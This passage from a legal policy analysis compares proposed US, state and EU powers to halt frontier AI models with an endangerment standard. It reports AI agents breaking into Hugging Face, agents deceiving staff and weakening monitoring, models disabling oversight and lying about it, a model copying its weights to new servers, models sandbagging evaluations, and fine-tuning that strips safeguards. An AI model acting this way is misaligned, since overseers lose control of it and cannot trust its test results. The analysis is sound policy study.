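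The bill is weakest where there is strong evidence of danger but no event. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The Secretary would have to wait for an event, because the model has done nothing unintended and nobody has died. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is how a developer would normally discover such an ability.

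Another part of the bill uses a risk-based test. When the department writes rules on the shutdown equipment companies must have, it must consider requiring a graduated system, from slowing a model down to switching it off, for use "when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". This test is close to an endangerment standard, but it governs what a company must be able to do, and the power to issue orders still depends on an incident.

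The department might also learn of an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report one.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could then go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not set a standard of review or a burden of proof. It also sets no expiry date for orders and no procedure for lifting them, so a shutdown could last until the department withdrew the order or a court set it aside. The maximum penalty for defying a shutdown order would be $20 million a day.

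### The FRONTIER Act: a present or impending risk

Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains an endangerment standard. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a frontier model upon finding that its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activity will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

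- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" as describing the risk, not the harm. If a model can already help someone build a weapon, the risk is present even if an attack is years away. EPA interprets its own emergency power the same way, but had to base that interpretation on court decisions rather than a statutory definition. In the Act, "imminent" excludes very little, because nearly any catastrophic risk a model poses today is a present one.

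A company could still argue that "imminent" must mean something more than the definition says. Courts normally apply a statute's own definitions, but they sometimes let the ordinary meaning of the defined term limit them. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to treat a woman's clumsy attempt to poison her husband's lover as use of a "chemical weapon", although the statute's definition seemed to cover it. A judge who thinks of an emergency as something about to happen might narrow "imminent catastrophic risk" in the same way.

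The bill sets no figure for how probable the harm must be, but it does fix how severe it must be. Under *Ethyl*, by contrast, a high probability could make up for a smaller harm. A model certain to kill 40 people would not meet the bill's test on deaths alone, nor would one likely to kill 60 people in six unrelated incidents. Losses in share value do not count toward the $1 billion.

The July text also leaves unclear how the test treats a danger that is already available elsewhere, so Commerce and a developer could each find support in it for their position. The definition excludes information that anyone can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. This suggests that a company cannot defend its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers. But the route for weapons covers only help that is "not publicly available", and help from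 a free model that anyone can download is arguably public. Anthropic made a defense of this kind in June, when it said that the jailbreak of Fable 5 also worked on other models.

### From provisional order to final order

Commerce could issue a provisional order before finishing its analysis, because the order requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk, not a technical assessment. Commerce must first notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.

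| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect when Commerce serves it on the developer |
| 3 | Commerce must have sent Congress a copy and the preliminary basis for it |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Commerce must have decided the matter, if the developer applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless Commerce has issued a final order |
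| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless Commerce renews it |

To issue a final order, Commerce must make the full finding in writing and give its factual basis and main reasons. If Commerce has published methods for assessing the risk in question, it must apply them first. It can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill does not cap the number of renewals, so Commerce could keep a model offline indefinitely without asking a court. EPA, by contrast, has to file a lawsuit to keep an emergency air-pollution order in effect beyond 60 days.

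The rules for ending an order are more detailed than those in most environmental statutes. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. Commerce must rescind the order once the developer meets the criteria or the risk is gone, and must answer a request to rescind within 14 days. An order can be limited to certain users or uses, or apply only while specified safeguards are missing. It also covers modified versions of the model and, unless Commerce decides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

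### Who has to prove the danger

The burden of proof changes as a case proceeds. At the expedited hearing, Commerce must give the developer all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill does not define adequate evidence, and the Secretary may choose the hearing officer.

In court, the developer has to show that the final order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The federal district court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction and must set a schedule within 10 days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. Commerce would therefore not have to persuade anyone outside the department that a catastrophe was likely, only that it had a rational basis for its concern. EPA's lead rule survived under the same deferential review, but Commerce might make its decision in a few weeks.

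Until Commerce issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on a claim that the statute or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If Commerce withdrew the provisional order or let it lapse, no court would ever decide whether it had been lawful. The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have fit easily within the provisional period.

The bill would still have made that dispute more orderly. Commerce would have had to put its preliminary basis in writing and tell Congress within three days. If Anthropic had requested a hearing, Commerce would have had to show the company its evidence. When Commerce lifted the order, it would have had to publish its reasons, with redactions for security and trade secrets, but if it had let the order lapse, it would have had to explain itself only to Congress.

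Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order issued for that reason under any other authority. But an official who cited a lesser threat to national security could try to use another law, and a court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

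In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which Commerce would have to ask a federal court before a model could be blocked (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Commerce would have to show "a foreseeable, imminent risk" that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model would cause harm on about the scale set in the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would report imminent risks within 72 hours. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

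Going to court first can be quick, as the judge's order during Birmingham's 1971 smog showed. But the danger there was immediate, and a dispute about what a model might do could be more like the Denka case, which ended without a ruling.

### Testing and reporting without a danger test

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over information on request. It would also bar anyone from deploying such a system without complying, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

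The ban depends on whether the developer cooperated with testing, so a company that cooperated could sell a model even if the tests found it dangerous. Deploying a harmless model would be illegal if its developer had refused testing. The bill defines "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and "scheming behavior", to guide the testing, but such an incident would not trigger an order. The bill leaves any permanent system with stronger powers to a plan that the department would send to Congress.

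The Senate has not passed S. 2938. In September 2026, its two sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as the FRONTIER Act, with the same thresholds and single-incident requirement. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the act gives no state official the power to halt a model, even if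 a report shows clear danger.

New York came closer to enacting an endangerment standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and a judge would have decided whether the standard was met. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but provides no power to halt a model.

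### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a sequence of powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists may alert the Commission's AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The Commission can then demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it may request measures from the provider. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

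The scientists need only a suspicion to start this process, but the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A systemic risk comes from the most capable models and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of their reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. "Reasonably foreseeable" is close to "may reasonably be anticipated" in the US Clean Air Act, but "substantiated" adds a demand for evidence that the Act leaves to the agency's judgment.

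The phrase about serious concern applies only to those measures. The next item in the same list lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its only stated condition is that the request be "necessary and appropriate". On its face, the text gives the most drastic power the loosest trigger. EU courts would probably correct for this, since they require official measures to be proportionate, but a drafter using the article as a model should set a stricter trigger for that power.

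These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They are not emergency powers in the American sense, because the Act sets no deadline for any of the steps and does not provide for a provisional order during an evaluation. The Act also encourages negotiation. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before requesting anything, and the Commission can make a provider's promises binding.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the government must show | What it may then do | Time limit |
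|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In House committee in late November | A covered incident has occurred, outside structured testing | Order a proportionate response, up to shutdown | None |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July, revision outlined in November | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
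| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to a few congressional offices | A "foreseeable, imminent risk" of mass harm | Ask a court to block the model | Not reported |
| S. 2938 | Introduced in 2025, not passed | The developer did not comply with the testing program | Penalize deployment | Until the developer complies |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No danger trigger | Penalize failures to publish or report | Not applicable |
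| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 1, 2027 | No danger trigger | Penalize failures to publish or report | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | "Serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation, "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal | Request mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | None |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and the agents used a model it had not released.

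Lieu and Moran announced the Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure. Lieu called it a response to the problem of a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Yet the bill might not have covered the incident, and the sponsors probably did not write it with it in mind, since the draft is dated July 13, more than a week before the disclosure.

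The main obstacle is the exclusion for structured testing. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of a test. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents left that environment when they reached another company's computers. This reading is more sensible because otherwise a developer could avoid the law by labeling a dangerous activity a test. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI would rely on those words.

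The bill could cover systems that are not offered to outside customers, although Broadband Breakfast also doubts this. To be a covered entity, a company must sell access to an expensive AI system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The definition of a covered technology, however, depends only on the cost of the computing used to develop it. OpenAI could therefore qualify through its commercial models, and its unreleased model could count as another covered technology. A new developer that had not yet sold anything would not be covered, even if its agents did exactly the same thing.

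A later incident fits the Kill Switch Act's trigger much better than a break-in at another company, so officials would have firmer grounds for acting on it. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI reported on October 20 that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring systems. The testing exclusion would not apply because this happened during ordinary work, and the bill lists both concealment from monitors and subversion of a monitoring mechanism.

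The FRONTIER Act has no general exclusion for testing, and it covers development and internal use as well as deployment. The break-in also matches two of its routes: an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. The difficulty is the scale of the harm, because Commerce would have to find a foreseeable and material risk that such agents would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

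Commerce could argue that agents able to break out of a test and into one company's systems might next reach a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI could answer that it had told the agents to look for weaknesses, and that agents trying only to do well on a test would have no reason to attack a hospital. Both arguments are reasonable, so a court applying arbitrary-and-capricious review might uphold Commerce whether it acted or declined to act. Judge Wright thought the same of EPA's decision on lead.

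If OpenAI had already stopped the agents and tightened the isolation of its tests, Commerce would also have to show that the danger remained. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Meghrig* suggests this could be difficult, because the Court held that waste already removed no longer met the emergency test. The bill's option of a narrow order would help, because Commerce could suspend only tests of hacking ability, and only until OpenAI had better isolation in place, without affecting the products customers were using.

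The other measures would have done little. Under S. 2938, the break-in would probably count as an adverse incident, and the Department of Energy could demand information about it but could not order the tests to stop. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in under that heading. The European Commission's enforcement powers would not take effect for another few days. Even if they had been in effect, the Commission would have had to investigate whether OpenAI's released models posed a similar risk, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

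### A danger with no incident

Some people worry less about any one event than about AI systems speeding up AI research. If models did most of the work of building their successors, each new generation could arrive before anyone had learned to control the last, and no single day would mark when this became dangerous.

Such an acceleration would not meet the Kill Switch Act's trigger. A model that does the research its developer assigned is pursuing an intended goal, and none of the listed incidents would have occurred. If the model began to hide its abilities or plant something in its successor, that would meet the trigger, but by then the acceleration might be well advanced.

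The FRONTIER Act covers work inside a company before any product is released, which is where most of this research would happen. But speed alone would not meet the definition, because the harm must arise from a single incident. Commerce could argue that rapid research makes it foreseeable that a more capable successor will escape its developer's control. The word "impending" and the power to cover models trained on a restricted model's outputs give this argument some support. But the Secretary would have to show how a particular model would lead, through a successor that may not exist yet, to one incident with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Opponents could object that this causal chain is too long, as EPA now does about greenhouse gases.

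In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Both steps were voluntary, and neither House bill would let an official order a pause simply because progress had become too fast to manage safely.

The testing program in S. 2938 would study whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and would report to Congress, but it would not restrict research inside a company. California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those assessments use the same single-incident definition as the FRONTIER Act.

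The European definition of systemic risk fits the problem best. It has no casualty threshold and does not require a single incident, and the Act's preamble lists models "training other models" as a risk. But a company that kept its most capable research model for internal use might never place it on the European market, and the Commission's authority over a model that nobody in Europe can buy is doubtful.

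## Applying the endangerment test to evidence about AI

A statute worded like the Clean Air Act could require the Secretary of Commerce to regulate frontier AI development if, in the Secretary's judgment, that development "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. Such a statute could cover a danger that builds up without any single incident.

Under an endangerment test, the Secretary of Commerce could make a finding before any of the incidents in the AI Kill Switch Act occurred, and without meeting the FRONTIER Act's requirement to trace more than 50 casualties to one event. Commerce could assess the industry as a whole, so a company could not escape regulation by showing that its model was harmless in isolation. Anyone could petition for a finding. Under the reasoning of *Massachusetts v. EPA*, Commerce would have to respond with reasons based on the statute, though few petitioners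 could show the injury needed to enforce that duty in court.

These gains depend on enough evidence to support a finding. In *Ethyl*, the court let EPA reason from suspected relationships, trends, theoretical projections and preliminary data, but not from "hunches or wild guesses". A record that Commerce assembled in late 2026 would contain both permissible evidence and guesswork.

### Incidents and experiments

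The Hugging Face break-in would probably be the first evidence in the record. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal systems and hacked into companies. These events are good evidence that frontier development can lead to cyberattacks on outsiders. They are weaker evidence of a danger to life, because it is still an inference that such attacks could reach a hospital or a power grid.

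In laboratory experiments, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe a 2023 experiment in which MIT researchers asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused, but after the researchers spent roughly $200 on extra training that removed its safeguards, it gave them step-by-step advice. The law professors concede that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

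Such experiments resemble the chamber study of lead, in which prisoners breathed measured doses. Researchers controlled the conditions in both, but the settings were artificial. The AI experiments are suggestive evidence that models have dangerous abilities, but almost no evidence of how often those abilities will cause harm outside the laboratory.

### The share of AI research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Claude models led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

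Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and models had done each task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. An agency would want someone else to repeat the grading. Anthropic also has mixed motives, since a high figure helps promote its product and supports its chief executive's call for a slower pace, but also makes regulation more likely.

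The trend is steep, but two data points are too few to determine its shape, so an official who used them to forecast a date would be guessing. If the February share was 1 percent and growth continued at the same exponential rate, Claude would lead all of the work by about November 2026. If the share rose in a straight line, it would reach 100 percent in early 2028.

AI leading a large share of research is also not in itself a harm. To treat it as part of a danger, Commerce would need evidence that people were losing the ability to check the work. Anthropic published figures on this too. In August its monitoring system examined more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review the 50 or so with the highest priority. A regulator could cite the number of blocked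 actions as a sign of danger, and Anthropic could cite it as proof that the monitoring works, but these figures don't show how many dangerous actions the system missed.

The automation trend is therefore suggestive evidence that AI is quickly taking over AI research at one company, but it is not yet evidence that the public is in danger.

### Projections of runaway progress

In the theory of runaway progress, AI systems help build better systems, which do the next round of research faster. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Judging by Anthropic's figures, AI now seems to be doing enough of the research to make dramatic acceleration realistic. Shortages of data or energy could still hold progress back, no matter how much of the research AI does.

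Commerce could reasonably use this projection because it has a stated mechanism and some supporting data. In *Ethyl*, the court accepted EPA's calculation for a "standard" man on a similar basis.

The next step, from fast progress to a system that nobody can control, is harder to support. According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave it the opportunity. Researchers have seen early forms of the first two in experiments. In one experiment, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. But their report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found too little evidence to determine whether such behavior would lead to a real loss of control.

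Commerce could fairly describe loss of control as a foreseeable result of continued progress, but it would be making a wild guess if it named the year or claimed to know that the chance was 5 percent rather than 0.5 percent.

### Experts who disagree

Some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject attempts to estimate the risk, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions."

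How an agency combines conflicting forecasts can matter more than the forecasts themselves. Suppose half the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and half put it at one in a million. The ordinary average is about 5 percent. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to proportional differences, is about 1 in 3,200. The first figure is about 160 times the second, and an agency cannot choose between them on statistical grounds alone.

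EPA avoided this problem in 2009 because the IPCC had already weighed the climate evidence and put probabilities on some of its conclusions. The AI report calls loss of control a risk of "uncertain likelihood". Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). His warning is serious, but it concerns the absence of proof that AI is safe, and an endangerment standard requires a showing of danger. OSHA lost the benzene case because it had treated the absence of a proven safe level as enough.

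Expert forecasts are more than hunches when the experts explain their reasoning, and Commerce could use them to interpret other evidence. Forecasts alone would be a poor basis for a finding.

On this record, a court applying arbitrary-and-capricious review would probably uphold a finding that frontier development may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public through cyberattacks. It might uphold a finding based on AI's help with biological weapons, if recent tests supported it. A finding based on runaway progress alone would be much more likely to be overturned. Commerce would be tempted to combine all three dangers in one finding and use the strong evidence on cyberattacks to justify controls meant for runaway progress, so a court should ask which danger each control addresses.

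### Where the comparison with lead holds

Nobody can run a controlled experiment to test whether a frontier model will cause a catastrophe, just as researchers could not ethically poison people to study exhaust. In both cases, requiring direct proof means waiting to act until people have been harmed.

The argument for early action is stronger for AI in one respect, because the danger can be harder to reverse. Americans' blood lead levels fell within a few years after refiners cut the lead in gasoline, although some of the children it had harmed may not have recovered. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, and loss of control over an AI system is by definition extremely difficult or impossible to reverse.

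Both problems also have several contributors. Any one AI company can argue that stopping its work would achieve little while its rivals continue, much as the lead manufacturers pointed to paint and food as other sources of lead. But the comparison is only partial, because the dangers from different models do not add up the way lead exposure does. The D.C. Circuit described lead in the bloodstream as "essentially fungible", meaning that a microgram from exhaust does the same damage as a microgram from food. If one model can help make a weapon and four others can't, the four have not contributed to that danger. Cumulative reasoning fits runaway progress better, because companies learn from one another's methods and feel pressure to match one another's speed.

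### Where it breaks down

Everyone in *Ethyl* agreed that lead was poisonous at high doses, and doctors had seen it cause anemia, paralysis and death. EPA had to work out what it did at lower doses. An agency assessing AI has to reason in the other direction, from small incidents to disasters larger than any that AI has caused.

AI also has no agreed measure of dose. The nearest substitute is the amount of computing used in training, which several laws and bills use to decide which models they cover. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) states that there was "no solid evidence" behind the thresholds then in use. No one can plot expected deaths against computing power, and there is no base rate of past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of another.

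Models may behave differently during a test, whereas lead has the same effect on blood whether or not anyone is measuring it. In one experiment, researchers told OpenAI's o3 model that a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge might lead to the removal of that knowledge. The model's written reasoning included the question "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" Other models have scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would restrict their release.

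A reassuring test result is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a normal blood test is that a patient is healthy. But if officials discounted every good result and accepted every bad one, no company could show that its model was safe. Bad results need scrutiny as well, since a model might misbehave in a contrived scenario and nowhere else.

Evidence about AI also becomes outdated quickly. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, stated that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that by July, OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days. The safety report's first edition had already needed an update before the second was due (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual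 report can track*).

According to the 2026 report, the length of tasks that agents can handle by themselves had doubled about every seven months since 2019. EPA took 34 months to move from its first notice on lead to a final rule. If the doubling continued at that pace, task length would grow about 29-fold in 34 months, and Commerce would be regulating systems very different from the ones in its record.

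The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, accepts that a full inquiry into an incident like the Hugging Face attack could take weeks or months. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days, possibly before such an inquiry was finished.

*Ethyl* is a better guide to whether an agency may act on incomplete evidence than to how it should weigh the evidence about AI. The judges could compare EPA's calculation with measured blood lead levels, but no comparable measurements exist for the gravest AI risks.

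### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The missing probabilities matter because, under *Ethyl*, the required probability falls as the possible harm grows. A 10 percent chance of 50 deaths gives 5 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths gives 8,000. If we simply multiply probability by harm, the second risk is 1,600 times as serious, even though it will almost certainly never happen.

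If 5 expected deaths are enough for a finding, the required chance of extinction is 5 in 8 billion, or 1 in 1.6 billion. No honest official could claim to know that the chance was lower than that for a powerful new technology, so the test would be met whatever evidence the agency had.

The same arithmetic can support the opposite decision. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a halted model would have stopped a pandemic that kills everyone, halting it results in an expected 8,000 deaths. Nobody can tell which of two such tiny probabilities is larger, and a test that counts only the model's dangers would leave out the chance that it would have saved lives.

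Many people who fear extinction from AI think the chance is far from tiny. If it is 1 in 100, an agency has ample reason to act, and the objection about tiny probabilities does not apply. A good rule should exclude merely imagined catastrophes without excluding those supported by real evidence.

**A minimum probability.** Congress could set a minimum, such as 1 in 1,000, below which no harm would count, however large.

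| Risk | Expected deaths | Meets a threshold of 5 expected deaths? | Also meets a minimum of 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 chance of 50 deaths | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 8 billion deaths | 8,000 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 2,000 chance of 8 billion deaths | 4 million | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100 chance of 8 billion deaths | 80 million | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows the problem with a strict minimum probability. An agency would have to ignore an expected 4 million deaths because the probability was half the required figure. Since nobody can measure the chance of extinction to within a factor of two, officials would choose the number that gave the result they wanted. Justice Marshall predicted this kind of behavior in the benzene case.

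The drafters would also have to specify whether a minimum risk applies to the event or to each person. The one-in-a-thousand example in the benzene case concerned the chance that a particular person would die. For extinction, that chance is the same as the chance of the event. But a 10 percent chance of 50 deaths is an expected 5 deaths, which, spread over some 330 million Americans, is a risk of about 1 in 66 million to each person. A minimum for individual risk could therefore exclude the 10 percent chance of a disaster and include the one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

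**A concrete mechanism.** The statute could require Commerce to describe each step from a model to the harm and give evidence for it. For loss of control, the steps could be the three conditions in the International AI Safety Report:

*P* = *a* × *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the chance that a system has the ability to undermine control, *b* is the chance that such a system would use that ability, and *c* is the chance that it would also have the opportunity. If each were 10 percent, their product would be 1 in 1,000. The estimates would be rough, but experts could debate each one separately, and new experiments could change one without requiring experts to revisit the others.

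This requirement would exclude a catastrophe that nobody can explain. But opponents would attack the least supported step in every causal argument, as EPA now does with greenhouse gases, and some real dangers occur in ways that nobody described beforehand. So a court should ask for a plausible mechanism with some support at each step, without requiring the agency to identify the exact one.

Congress could require at least two independent kinds of evidence with different weaknesses, such as incidents and controlled tests. EPA's evidence on how much lead people absorbed from the air would have met this requirement. The requirement would be harder to meet for AI because AI companies supply much of the data. For example, Anthropic's automation figures come from its own records and from grading by its own model. The company says it will give outside evaluators access to verify its measurements.

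Requiring a mechanism and independent evidence would be more useful than setting a numerical minimum. Both make the agency explain why it fears a particular harm, as the word "reasonably" in the 1977 text also requires. A written rule excluding purely speculative risks could then deal with the extremes without forcing officials to invent a number.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

How long to wait for better evidence is partly a political question. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, gives a more pessimistic version of the evidence dilemma, warning that clear proof may come only after it is too late to act.

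In September 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, Bommasani and colleagues argued that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of the risks that meets a "high evidentiary standard". They worried that a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, stating that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science."

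They also propose that researchers measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. This measurement is useful to an official deciding which model to restrict. But requiring it before any finding would come close to Judge Wilkey's test for lead from exhaust, which EPA could not have met in 1973. The proposal does not define "high evidentiary standard", but on a strict reading that standard would also have blocked the lead rule.

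Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are harder to study than others, and unprecedented harms leave no data until they happen. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, it had flown nine successful missions, which helped engineers discount warnings about the tenth. They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. Similarly, the D.C. Circuit wrote that the lead industry had for years "refused to accept the developing evidence" about exhaust.

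They add that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 proposal had industry affiliations it did not disclose. This is a good reason to check the proposal carefully, but it does not refute it. People can also ask for evidence in good faith, and a company facing a shutdown is entitled to see some.

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, pay for outside risk assessments or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these cost less and produce the missing information.

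That concession matters for an endangerment standard, which would mainly authorize substantive rules such as limits on training or release. Their paper supports collecting the evidence immediately but does not show that the present record would justify a halt. Arbel and colleagues go further and conclude that uncertainty about both the costs and the benefits of AI favors precaution. But uncertainty on both sides does not by itself favor either. The better argument for precaution is that people can usually still enjoy a delayed benefit but may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

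The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, reports of harmful events and an early-warning system. They propose a blueprint, in legal terms a list of triggers, that matches conditions such as a specific dangerous capability to policy responses before anyone knows whether those conditions will occur. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later supported "evidence-generating policy" and counted systematic analysis as evidence, because the science of testing AI is immature.

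They still disagree about what to do if the danger grows faster than the evidence. A high standard would make the government wait, while an endangerment standard would let it act on suggestive evidence and accept more false alarms. Process rules would reduce this tradeoff. Mandatory incident reports would begin to supply a base rate, and outside assessments would give Commerce better evidence than a model's grading of its own work.

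## False alarms, misuse and reversal: risks and drafting choices

An endangerment standard for AI would let officials act on suggestive evidence, so they would sometimes halt a harmless model. They could also abuse the power, fail to use it or lose it in court, and a later administration could abandon it. Drafters can reduce each of these risks, but doing so usually increases another.

### Sunstein's objection

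Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of precaution in American law. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) attacks the principle's strong form, which requires whoever creates a risk to prove that the activity is safe. He argued that it "leads in no direction at all" because regulation creates risks too. Holding back a new drug spares some patients its side effects but leaves others untreated, so a rule against creating risks forbids both approving the drug and delaying it.

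Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, fear whatever comes easily to mind, and think about how bad an outcome would be instead of how likely it is. Most often, they neglect the side effects of regulation.

An endangerment standard avoids part of this objection because it requires the government to show danger rather than the company to prove safety. Sunstein also accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation. But his point about side effects still applies, because the Clean Air Act's test does not account for the people a model might help to cure. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

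Defenders of precaution reply that the risks of acting and of not acting are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* compares offshore drilling, which can cause irreversible damage, with saving energy, which it says carries no appreciable risk. That understates the drawbacks of saving energy, but officials can compare how large and how long-lasting each harm would be.

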